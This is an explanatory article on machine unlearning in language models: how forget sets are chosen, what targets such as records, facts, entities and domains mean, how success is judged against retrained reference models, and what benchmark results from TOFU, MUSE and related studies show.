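# Forget Sets and the Target of Unlearning in Language Models

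## What is machine unlearning, and why does it need a forget set?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data, a piece of knowledge or a habit of behaviour from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. Researchers first worked on it for classifiers, which assign each input a label from a fixed list. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), experts and policymakers began around 2016 to present it as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Large language models write text, so people now also want to use unlearning to control what a model can say, whatever it learned that from.

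An unlearning method needs examples to train on, not just a statement of what the model should forget. These examples are usually called the forget set. Someone has to choose them, and many problems in unlearning come from that choice.

### Why nobody can simply delete a passage

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. After training on an enormous body of text, the model keeps only the weights. Each passage has slightly changed many weights that many other passages also changed.

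A training passage isn't stored in any one place in the model. Some passages can still be recovered nearly word for word. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 15,000 extracts of 200 tokens each that earlier research had shown to be recoverable from the GPT-Neo family of models. Even for these, the weights hold a tendency to give the right next token the highest score at each step. Facts are harder still to locate, because a model may have picked up a person's home town from twenty different pages and can state it in a sentence that none of them contained.

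Bogen and colleagues point out that the owner of training data can search it and delete a document, as with a database. But deleting the document doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

### Who asks for removal

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies erase their personal data, and California's privacy act gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. It is still disputed whether Article 17 covers trained models as well as the records used to train them, though Bogen and colleagues note that machine-learning papers commonly assume it does.

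Copyright holders also put pressure on developers, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, cite the suits against OpenAI and Meta as examples. Copyright protects the wording of a work but not its facts or ideas, so a novelist may have grounds to object to a model that recites her chapters but not to one that can name her hero.

Safety requests are different again because they concern a capability and often no particular text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that users find prompts that get around a model's training to refuse dangerous questions, but that a model without the dangerous knowledge can't reveal it even then.

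These groups do not all need the same remedy. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates the effect of training data on the weights, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of the outputs. A model can still produce text similar to a removed document, and suppressed content may remain in the weights.

### The standard objective

Most unlearning of language models consists of further training with two aims at once. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write it as

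$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big].$$

The procedure adjusts the model's weights, $\theta$. $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the forget set, and $\mathcal{D}_r$ is the retain set, the texts on which the model's behavior should not change. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as a question, with a response $y$, such as its answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set written beneath it. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model moves away from the forget example, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ falls as the model does better on the retain example. The coefficient $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much the retain set counts.

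The usual retain loss is the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after input $x$. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still describes the two-part form as the typical objective.

The best-known methods differ mainly in what they do to a forget example.

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, changing the weights so that the response in the forget example becomes less probable. It sets no floor, so the push goes on after the response has become improbable.
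- Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, introduced, lowers the response's probability relative to what the original model gave it. The push weakens as that probability drops.
- SimNPO, the proposal of Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model and scales the push by the length of the response.
- UNDIAL takes the original model's own scores for the next token, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of the unwanted token, and trains the model towards that adjusted prediction.
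- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal signals. As *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it, RMU perturbs the activations in a few layers.
- Refusal training teaches the model to answer the forget question with "I don't know" or something similar.

The retain term is there because training a model to forget some data also makes it forget other things. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish.

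All six methods take $\mathcal{D}_f$ as given. The formula doesn't include what someone wanted removed, so a method can make the forget loss arbitrarily low on examples that don't capture it.

### From a request to a test: one invented case

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most unlearning requests in the research name specific text sequences. People outside research rarely make requests that way. Suppose a nurse named Ines Varga writes to the company behind a chatbot, "Please remove my details from your model." A local newspaper once reported on her illness, a forum thread contains her home address, and a hospital page lists her job. Any claim that the company has succeeded involves four separate things: her request, the target, the forget set and the test questions.

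Her letter is vague, so the company will have to guess what she wants removed, and why, unless it asks her. "Details" might mean her address and illness, or her job as well, or every mention of her name. Yoon and colleagues find the same problem in "forget Stephen King", which could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. Her reason also affects what the company should do. If she objects that nobody had her consent, she may be entitled only to have her records taken out of the training data. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model's inferences about her from other people's properly obtained data might then be acceptable. If she fears that strangers will learn of her illness, it hardly matters where the model's answer comes from.

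Suppose a woman wants her address and illness removed from a model but is happy for it to retain where she works. The target is then whatever in the model allows it to state those two facts. Targets range from a single record to a whole field of knowledge. The target is hard to delimit because facts imply other facts. A model that can no longer state her street name but can still say that she lives opposite the town's only cinema still reveals her address. If the target is too broad, unlearning also removes facts she wanted to keep, or facts about others, such as the hospital's opening hours or her brother's address. *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (2026) tests this situation on models that handle images and text. The models should forget some attributes of a fictitious person and retain others, and the evaluation scores the two separately.

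Next the company needs a forget set. Training corpora are seldom organised by the person they describe, so its engineers search for her name. They find the newspaper article but miss the forum thread, which misspells her surname, and they pick up two pages about a different Ines Varga. They might instead write questions and answers about her and train on those, in which case the forget set contains no text from the original training data. Either way, the set is an approximation. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) describes it as often only a "partial" proxy for what people want removed, since similar information may appear elsewhere in the corpus. Omissions lead to under-forgetting, where the model can still reveal the address. Including everything the newspaper printed that month risks over-forgetting, where the model also loses unrelated local news. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg,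 Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods improved substantially when trained on data that marked more carefully what to forget and what to keep, and concluded that the data matters as much as the algorithm.

An unlearning test should include questions that weren't used in the unlearning itself. If the forget set contains "Where does Ines Varga live?" and the test asks only that question, a model can pass by learning to dodge that one sentence. It may still answer someone who asks which street to send her flowers to. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) notes that earlier work often trained on the entire forget set and held nothing back for testing. *LACUNA* (2026) sets out three stricter criteria: answers on the forget prompts should change, the change should carry over to unseen prompts with the same meaning, and answers on the retain prompts should stay the same.

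Mistakes in this chain do not show up later by themselves. If the engineers write the test from their forget set, it will not cover anything revealed only in the forum thread, and the score will look excellent even if the model still knows it. The test has to be based on the target, so someone must work out the target first. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, lists deciding what a model should lose and keep among the field's persistent challenges.

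### The retrained reference

There is an older and cleaner idea of success. Train a new model from the start on everything except the forget set, and ask whether the unlearned model behaves like it. This retrained reference is what the field calls the gold standard. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give different models, and the definition compares distributions of models. In the notation of Yoon and colleagues, unlearning succeeds approximately if

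$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\leq\tau,$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ a model trained only on the remaining data, $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution of each over repeated runs, $\mathrm{Dist}$ a chosen measure of distance (between weights, or between outputs) and $\tau$ the tolerance. With $\tau = 0$ the two are indistinguishable.

For a large model, this reference rarely exists. Building it requires the full training data and repeating the entire training run, and every new batch of requests would require another run. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes a scheme called SISA, which splits the training data into shards so that a deletion means retraining only a small part. On deep networks, SISA sped up exact deletion by about a factor of ten. But a developer has to train that way from the beginning.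 Bogen and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example of a finished model that nobody can convert afterwards.

The main benchmarks deal with this in different ways:

- TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consists of 200 invented author profiles with 20 question-answer pairs each, some of which the model must forget.
- MUSE measures the removal of news articles and books on six criteria, among them verbatim copying and whether an attacker can tell that the model saw the text.
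- RWKU targets what ordinary models know about famous people and probes it with varied and adversarial questions.
- WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) explains that TOFU and MUSE first teach the model the forget data through a short extra round of training, whereas RWKU and WMDP start from off-the-shelf models. The extra round makes it practical to produce a reference model, because researchers can repeat it without the forget data. RWKU and WMDP have no such reference.

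Comparing the scores to a reference changes how we interpret them. Fan and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on the news part of MUSE with LLaMA2-7B, a small model by today's standards. The scores below measure overlap with the true text or answer, and a higher score means more overlap.

| Model | Copies forget texts | Answers questions on forget texts | Answers questions on retain texts |
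|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |

The retrained model does not score zero on the forget texts, because a model can guess some of a news story and overlap with some of its phrasing without having read it. Gradient ascent does score zero, but only because it wrecked the model. NPO and SimNPO copy far less than the retrained model does, yet answer more questions about the same articles, so the same run forgets too much as measured by copying and too little as measured by question answering. Both errors are visible only by comparison with the retrained model's scores in the second row.

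However, the retrained reference model inherits every mistake in the forget set. If the engineers missed the forum thread about Ines Varga, retraining will include that thread, so the reference model will learn her address, and an unlearning method that matches that model perfectly will leave the address in place. Retraining can fall short even when the forget set is complete. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's holiday photos from Disney World.

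Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing a precisely specified forget set, judged against retraining or a stated substitute for it. They would call everything else suppression, editing or alignment. They have a good case about evidence, because a model that refuses every question about a text can score well while the text still influences its weights. They grant that a requester may want more than retraining delivers, such as a model that doesn't state a fact still present in the remaining data, but they treat that as a matter of policy. The stricter vocabulary would make claims easier to compare, but it does little to help the company with the nurse's letter, because the definition requires a list of texts and her letter didn't include one.

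## What can a model be asked to forget?

Ines Varga's letter could refer to one newspaper article or to every trace of her name. The size of the target determines what would count as success and whether anyone could write the target down. The table lists targets from smallest to largest.

| Target | Who might ask | What counts as success | Can anyone list its contents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training example, such as a patient record | A person who never agreed to its use | The model behaves like one that never trained on the record | Yes, with access to the training data |
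| One fact, such as a home address | A person whom the fact could harm | The model doesn't reveal the fact, however someone asks | The fact, yes; every sentence that conveys it, no |
| One work's exact wording | An author or publisher | The model doesn't reproduce passages but may discuss the work | Yes, though copies and quotations lie scattered through the corpus |
| One entity, such as a person or a fictional character | A private person or a rights holder | The model knows nothing about the entity | Only if researchers invented the entity |
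| A whole domain, such as biosecurity | A developer or government worried about misuse | The model can't help with the domain's tasks but keeps neighbouring knowledge | No, and its edges are unclear too |

Developers also try to unlearn behaviours, such as toxic replies, which have no contents to list in this sense.

Forgetting a record is different from forgetting a fact in it. If a newspaper printed a diagnosis that also appears in a hospital record, a model retrained without the record may still state the diagnosis. That is enough for a patient who objected to the use of the record, but not for one who wanted the model to forget the diagnosis.

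Forgetting a whole class is a different problem from forgetting the same number of randomly chosen examples. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny shows this with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equal classes. When an unlearning method removed a random tenth of the photographs, strong membership-inference attacks, which try to tell whether a model trained on a given example, did no better than guessing. Existing methods failed when asked to remove one whole class, which is also a tenth of the data. After a random removal, the classifier can still learn what a truck is from the remaining trucks. If every truck is removed, it has to treat a truck as a model retrained without trucks would, which probably means calling it a car more often than a frog. Existing methods lowered the probability of the forgotten class but neglected how the rest was divided among the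 other classes, and an attack that examined the neighbouring classes exposed this flaw. On that attack, a new method that imitates the retrained model's pattern of probabilities narrowed the gap to retraining by 46% compared with the best earlier method.

### Real and ideal forget sets

*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines instance-level forgetting, which removes a specific statement or passage, and domain-level forgetting, which removes knowledge tied to a broad subject, such as the Harry Potter universe. For each, it defines a real forget set, which contains the matching texts in the training corpus, and an ideal forget set, which adds texts that carry the same information.

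Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training corpus. For a requested statement $q_{\text{inst}}$, the real forget set is

$$\mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}}=\{x\in\mathcal{D}\mid x=q_{\text{inst}}\}.$$

For a requested domain $q_{\text{dom}}$, a function $\phi$ assigns each text to a domain, and the real forget set is

$$\mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}}=\{x\in\mathcal{D}\mid \phi(x)=q_{\text{dom}}\}.$$

The ideal forget set extends the real one:

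$$\mathcal{D}_f^{\text{ideal}}=\mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}}\cup\{x'\notin\mathcal{D}\mid \exists\, x\in\mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}},\; x'\sim x\}.$$

The sign $\sim$ means that two texts have equivalent meaning, which for Xu and colleagues includes paraphrases and logical entailments. They present the ideal set as a statement of intent, and the practical standard is still retraining without the real set.

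Their example of an instance is "Ron is 16 years old." The real forget set contains every copy of exactly that sentence. If the sentence never occurs in the corpus, the real forget set is empty, but a model could still learn Ron's age from a birthday scene. Retraining without an empty set means training on the same data again, so by this standard a model that answers "16" has nothing to unlearn.

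The ideal set is meant to close that gap by adding "Ron is sixteen" and "Ron, who turned 16 in March". Taken literally, the formula doesn't do this. Each added text must match something in the real set, so an empty real set gives an empty ideal set. Each added text must also lie outside the corpus, so a paraphrase that the model trained on belongs to neither set. The paper's method, BiForget, avoids both problems by starting from the requested statement and having the model reword it.

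At the domain level, the request is "Harry Potter", and the real forget set contains the novels, plot summaries, reviews and fan discussions. The same sentence is one small item among them if $\phi$ recognises it, which it may not, because five words about somebody called Ron could describe anyone. After instance-level forgetting, the model should lose Ron's age but still know that he is Harry's friend, whereas after domain-level forgetting it shouldn't know who he is. Because $\phi$ gives each text a single domain, a history of boarding-school fiction with one chapter on Hogwarts must be forgotten or kept as a whole.

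Entailment makes it hard to decide what a forget request covers. "Ron is 16" entails "Ron is a teenager", but someone who wants the first forgotten may not want the second forgotten too. Two texts can also entail the requested sentence together when neither is equivalent to it. For example, one might give Ron's year of birth and the other the year of a scene, which together give his age. A definition that compares texts with the request one at a time misses them.

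### What retraining leaves behind

Bogen and colleagues divide the possible targets of unlearning into observed information, which the training data contains explicitly, and latent information, which the data doesn't contain but a trained model can derive. In their example, one text mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. They use the term "higher-order concepts" for complex combinations of the two kinds of information, such as "Spiderman", "justice" or mathematical reasoning. They admit that they can't draw an exact line between a complicated inference and a concept.

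Deleting data, removing what a model infers from data and suppressing outputs are separate goals. Deletion works only on information that appears in the data. No document states where Carlos will be on Thursday, so only the texts that imply it can be deleted, and each of those may be there for good reasons. Suppression can act on an inferred answer, but only by making it less likely or blocking it.

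Any of these goals can succeed while another fails. A model trained without any text that contains a certain phone number may still produce the number if it has learned how phone numbers look. A model retrained without a patient's records may still give the right diagnosis to a user who supplies the patient's address and age, because it trained on data from similar people. Suppression can even conflict with deletion, since a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must have learned what Spiderman looks like.

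Deleting more data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween remain. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might work, but it would also remove a lot of material that nobody asked to have removed. Bogen and colleagues find the same difficulty with dangerous chemistry, because a high school curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules.

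In a comparison by Xu and colleagues on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, the reference model scored 28.9 on questions about the books' content and 14.3 on reproducing their text, even though the benchmark's extra round of training left the books out. These scores give some idea of what survives in practice, but they are weak evidence for inference in particular. Some of the score is chance overlap, as with the news articles, and the base model may already have been trained on Harry Potter in pretraining.

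### From some facts about a person to all of them

Most unlearning experiments tell the method exactly which facts to remove. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied requests to remove everything a model knows about a person. Nobody can check the result for a real person, because nobody has a full list of what the model knows about them. They therefore used TOFU's invented authors, each covered by 20 question-answer pairs that make up everything the model has learned about that author. They trained Llama2-7B-Chat and Phi-1.5, both small models from 2023, on these pairs and then removed 20 authors, one at a time.

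Each removal used one of two forget sets. The first was the author's full list of 20 pairs, an ideal case because a developer would never have that list. The second imitated a real request, in which the developer has only a name. To build it, the researchers prompted the model to write questions about the author and took its most likely answers. They then asked the model five times whether each answer was right, shuffling the order of "yes" and "no", and kept 20 pairs that it judged right every time. They tested every removal on the full list.

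The main measure, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never trained on the author. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the two. The table also gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer to five false ones, where guessing would give about 0.17. The results are for Llama2-7B-Chat, which before unlearning scored 0.03 on forget quality and 0.66 on choosing the true answer.

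| Method | Forget quality, full list | Forget quality, elicited set | True answer chosen, full list | True answer chosen, elicited set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Training towards "I don't know", with retain loss | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
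| NPO with retain loss | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

NPO did best with the full list and worst with the elicited set. On Phi-1.5 its forget quality also dropped sharply, from 0.51 to 0.08, though plain gradient ascent dropped slightly further, from 0.52 to 0.06. Ma and colleagues suggest that current methods concentrate on the forget set itself, which makes the effect less likely to spread to other facts about the same person. This is plausible, since a method that leaves everything outside the forget set alone works well when the set is the whole target but misses the rest of the target when the set is only a sample. The forget-quality figures are rough, because a test on 20 questions can't reliably tell two models apart. The answer-choice figures don't depend on that test, and they show the same weakness in four of the five methods.

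The elicited sets missed most of what the model knew. Ma and colleagues scored how well each set covered the full list, based on similarity in meaning. The sets scored about 0.31, where the full list scores 1. The researchers then swapped true pairs into the elicited sets while keeping the size at 20. As coverage rose, forget quality rose for most methods, and the models' general usefulness hardly changed.

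Eliciting more pairs was a worse solution. Going from 10 pairs to 40 raised coverage only from 0.21 to 0.41 and took an average of 36 rounds of prompting instead of one. Larger sets improved forgetting but required more training steps, and general usefulness fell noticeably for every method except the one that teaches the model to refuse.

Refusal training also damaged the model's answers about other invented authors, whom nobody had asked it to forget. Their overlap with the true answers fell from 0.98 to 0.14. Yet the model scored highest of all on general usefulness, because that score covered real authors and world facts but not the other invented authors. When the target is a whole person, facts about similar people are most at risk, so a test of general knowledge can miss the damage.

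This work covers only small models and knowledge the researchers added themselves, which Ma and colleagues found more fragile than knowledge from pretraining. The underlying difficulty remains, since most approaches to entity-level unlearning still assume a predefined forget set, according to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026).

Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. The same paper credits TOFU with introducing entity-level unlearning, while Xu and colleagues use TOFU to test instance-level forgetting. Ma and colleagues classify Harry Potter as an entity, whereas Xu and colleagues classify it as a domain. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a method "works on TOFU" unless they know whether the forget set contained everything about the author.

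### Does it matter where the model learned it?

Someone who runs a chatbot might think most of these distinctions don't matter. Nobody can tell from the weights whether the model learned an address from a forum thread or a phone directory, or inferred it. A company that builds on another company's model may never see the training corpus, and users see only the outputs. On this view, a model has forgotten something if it doesn't reveal it, and nobody can or needs to establish where the model learned it.

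Bogen and colleagues concede much of this, and think that people who ask for unlearning often really want suppression. A 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union is a loose legal precedent. It held that Google should keep certain links out of name searches on the European versions of its search engine, but did not necessarily require the company to delete the underlying data.

However, some requests are about the source of what a model learned, as when a person never consented to the use of her records. Independent creation is a defence in American copyright law, so the law can treat two identical outputs differently if only one was copied. Bogen and colleagues add that it is very hard to prove by retraining whether an output was copied. A model retrained without a plaintiff's work may still have trained on copies or adaptations of it, and two models can give different outputs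 even if they trained on the same data. The source can still matter to the person asking, even when it is hard to establish.

"Behaviour" is also a problem because it covers far more than any test can sample. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, refusal training cut the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones from 0.98 to 0.01. The model appeared to have forgotten the author, but when given a choice of six answers, it still picked the true one 52% of the time. Bogen and colleagues also point to research in which a model that had unlearned biohazard information recovered the ability after further training on harmless, unrelated text. A company can partly guard against this if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights, since anyone can then do the further training.

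The behavioural view is therefore weakest for a single record used without permission, because the complaint is entirely about where the data came from. It is strongest for a person or a domain, because there is no complete set of texts whose removal anyone could verify. But a fair behavioural test needs questions that cover the whole target, and writing them requires the same list that nobody could supply for the forget set.

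## Should forget data be documents, questions and answers, or stand-in texts?

To remove Ines Varga's address, the company's engineers could give an unlearning method the newspaper article, a question about her with its answer, or some other text that states where she lives. All three contain the same fact, but the method trains the model against different words in each case.

### One address in three formats

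Suppose the article contains the sentence "Ines Varga, who lives at 14 Mill Lane, returned to work on Monday." A document has no question and no answer, so the whole text counts as the response. Gradient ascent on a document of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ minimises

$$\ell_f^{\text{doc}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which lowers the probability of every token given the tokens before it. If each word is one token, the sentence has thirteen, and only "14", "Mill" and "Lane" give the address away. The training also makes "at" less likely after "lives" and "to" less likely after "returned", and the model needs that knowledge of English for everything else.

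The engineers could instead write the question "Where does Ines Varga live?" with the answer "14 Mill Lane". The question is now the input $x$, and the sum usually runs only over the $m$ tokens of the answer:

$$\ell_f^{\text{QA}}=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Every penalised word is now part of the address. But the formula directly lowers the probability of the address only after this particular question. Any effect on the newspaper's sentence, or on a request to list the residents of Mill Lane, has to come from the resulting changes to the weights.

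If the address came from the forum thread that the engineers never found, they could write a stand-in, such as "Nurse Ines Varga has her home at 14 Mill Lane", and train against it with the same loss as a real document, which penalises the ordinary words too. But the model may never have trained on this sentence, so unlearning it helps only if that also weakens whatever lets the model complete the thread's version. A mistake in the stand-in could make the model more likely to give the real address, because training against "16 Mill Lane" lowers the probability of "16" and may raise that of "14".

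### What each method can train on

The format also limits the choice of method. *DUET* (2026), which proposes a method that needs only questions, compares the forget data that several methods require. The table adds direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another.

| Method | What each forget example must contain |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO | Text to make less probable, either a document or the answer to a question |
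| RMU | Text on which to disturb the model's activations; plain documents are enough |
| Refusal training | A question and a refusal |
| DPO | A question, a refusal and the original answer |
| The method in *DUET* | A question |

Refusal training needs questions because a refusal doesn't make sense as part of a document. "I don't know" is a reasonable reply to "Where does Ines Varga live?" but not a reasonable way to continue "Ines Varga, who lives at".

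A method can need forget data with answers even if it uses no refusals. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the change in a model's activations that makes the original answer more likely, then push the activations towards the opposite point. The developer doesn't have to choose a replacement reply, but each example must still mark which words are the answer.

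### Replacing every word's target: "Who's Harry Potter?"

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), the best-known early attempt to forget documents, tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B-Chat. It tackles the problem of ordinary words directly, and begins by explaining why simply penalising the text fails. If Harry introduces himself, penalising "Harry" after "My name is" damages the model's grasp of how people introduce themselves. Penalising "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend takes many training steps, and then the model's top choice switches to "Hermione".

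They wanted a different target for each token, namely the word that a model would have predicted if it had never read the books. They approximated it in five steps:

1. They trained a copy of the model further on the forget set. This "reinforced" copy continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt points to the books.
2. They had GPT-4 pick out distinctive expressions from passages and suggest neutral replacements. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch.
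3. They swapped these terms into each block of text and ran the original model on the result, which gave a vector $v_{\text{neutral}}$ of scores for every possible next token.
4. They ran the reinforced copy on the unchanged text to get $v_{\text{reinforced}}$, and lowered the score of each token that the copy favoured more strongly.
5. They took the highest-scoring token at each position as the new label and trained the original model on the unchanged text with these labels, for roughly 150 steps.

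The fourth step uses the formula

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{neutral}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{neutral}}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces negative differences with zero and $\alpha$, set to 5, controls the strength of the correction. In one passage the new label for "Harry" was "Jack", and the label for "wands" was "gaze". An extra rule dealt with names that recur in a block, because otherwise the model would have learned sentences in which Harry walks up to someone and introduces himself as Jon.

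The forget set in "Who's Harry Potter?" combined 2.1 million tokens from the books with a million tokens of generated discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries, so about a third of it was stand-in text.

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich gave the model 300 prompts based on passages from the books and had GPT-4 judge whether the continuations showed knowledge of the books. This "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, fell from 0.577 to 0.557. The model still leaked knowledge in a few cases, such as naming Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that their forget set covered too little of the Harry Potter world outside the books, and warned that non-fiction, with fewer distinctive names, might be harder to forget.

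They published the model so that others could attack it. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) confirmed that it did worse than the original on familiarity, by 77% in their runs. But it did about as well as the original on trivia questions, and better on short-answer ones. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activations could also pick out the right answer to easy questions as accurately as those trained on the original's. The model had also lost familiarity with English mythology and the production of the films, which nobody had asked it to forget.

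Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score favored the method, since a high score requires words specific to the books and the training had steered the model away from those words. The training data was running text and the original test mostly had the model continue running text, so the result was weak evidence of how the model would answer questions. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports a further weakness, that questions in Russian easily drew out facts about Harry Potter after an unlearning attempt that had seemed successful.

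### Wording and knowledge in MUSE

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) test wording and knowledge separately. Their two forget sets are made up of documents, one with 0.8 million tokens of BBC news articles and the other with 1.1 million tokens of the Harry Potter books. To measure copying, they give the model the start of a passage and score how closely its continuation matches the real one. To measure knowledge, they score its answers to questions that GPT-4 wrote from excerpts. The two tests overlap slightly, because the answer to one sample question is a line that Aunt Petunia says.

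The table shows some of their results. A higher score again means more overlap. "Retain penalty" means a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

| Model | News: copying | News: answers | Books: copying | Books: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 14.3 | 28.9 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
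| NPO with retain penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 17.0 | 25.0 |
| Simplified "Who's Harry Potter?" | 19.7 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 55.7 |

On the news articles, NPO with retain loss showed the same split between copying and answers that Fan and colleagues found. The simplified version of "Who's Harry Potter?" showed it on the books, where copying fell close to the reference and answers hardly changed. But each method gave a different pattern on the other corpus. Every method in the table received documents, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

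The bottom row is also a weak test of Eldan and Russinovich's method. The version in MUSE subtracts the reinforced model's extra preferences when the model generates text, and leaves out the dictionary of neutral terms. When Eldan and Russinovich removed that dictionary from their own method, it failed on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends.

Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, turned both MUSE corpora into lists of facts and found that the benchmark's questions covered 0.8% of the facts in the news set and 7.1% of those in the books. About a third of the facts in each forget set also appeared in the retain set, so a model should still know them. Counting those facts raised the average overlap score from 19.7% to 26.1%.

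The overlap matters most when someone reads a score on its own. Comparing it with the retrained reference's score accounts for the overlap, because that model has learned the shared facts too. Jiang and colleagues generated about 180,000 new questions and reported roughly a thousand times more cases of remembered knowledge. Much of that increase must come from asking far more questions, but it shows how many individual leaks a 100-question test can miss.

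### Forgetting in one format, testing in another

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested whether unlearning transfers between formats, with 200 famous people as targets. They used question-answer pairs for refusal training and DPO, and plain text for gradient ascent and NPO. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell in four kinds of test. In the "spelled out" test, the model had to give its answer one character at a time, so it used different tokens. These are the relative falls for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

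| Method | Forget format | Question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Plain text | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | Plain text | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Refusal training | Questions | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | Questions | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

Refusal training worked best on the format used in training and had almost no effect on multiple choice. Unlearning with plain text carried over well to questions and fill-in-the-blank tests, but much less to tests where the answer was a letter or a string of characters. Ye and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly suppress particular tokens. In their example, a model that avoids writing "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth can still pick the letter next to it on a multiple-choice test.

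Damage to other knowledge also depended on the format. Refusal training cut the probability of correct answers on the retain set by 48% for questions but only 5% for multiple choice. A developer who checked for this damage with a multiple-choice exam would have missed most of it.

The advantage of plain text didn't hold on the other model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, where gradient ascent and NPO lowered multiple-choice probabilities by only 3% to 4%, compared with about 11% for refusal training and DPO. This experiment also changed both the method and the format, so it can't separate their effects.

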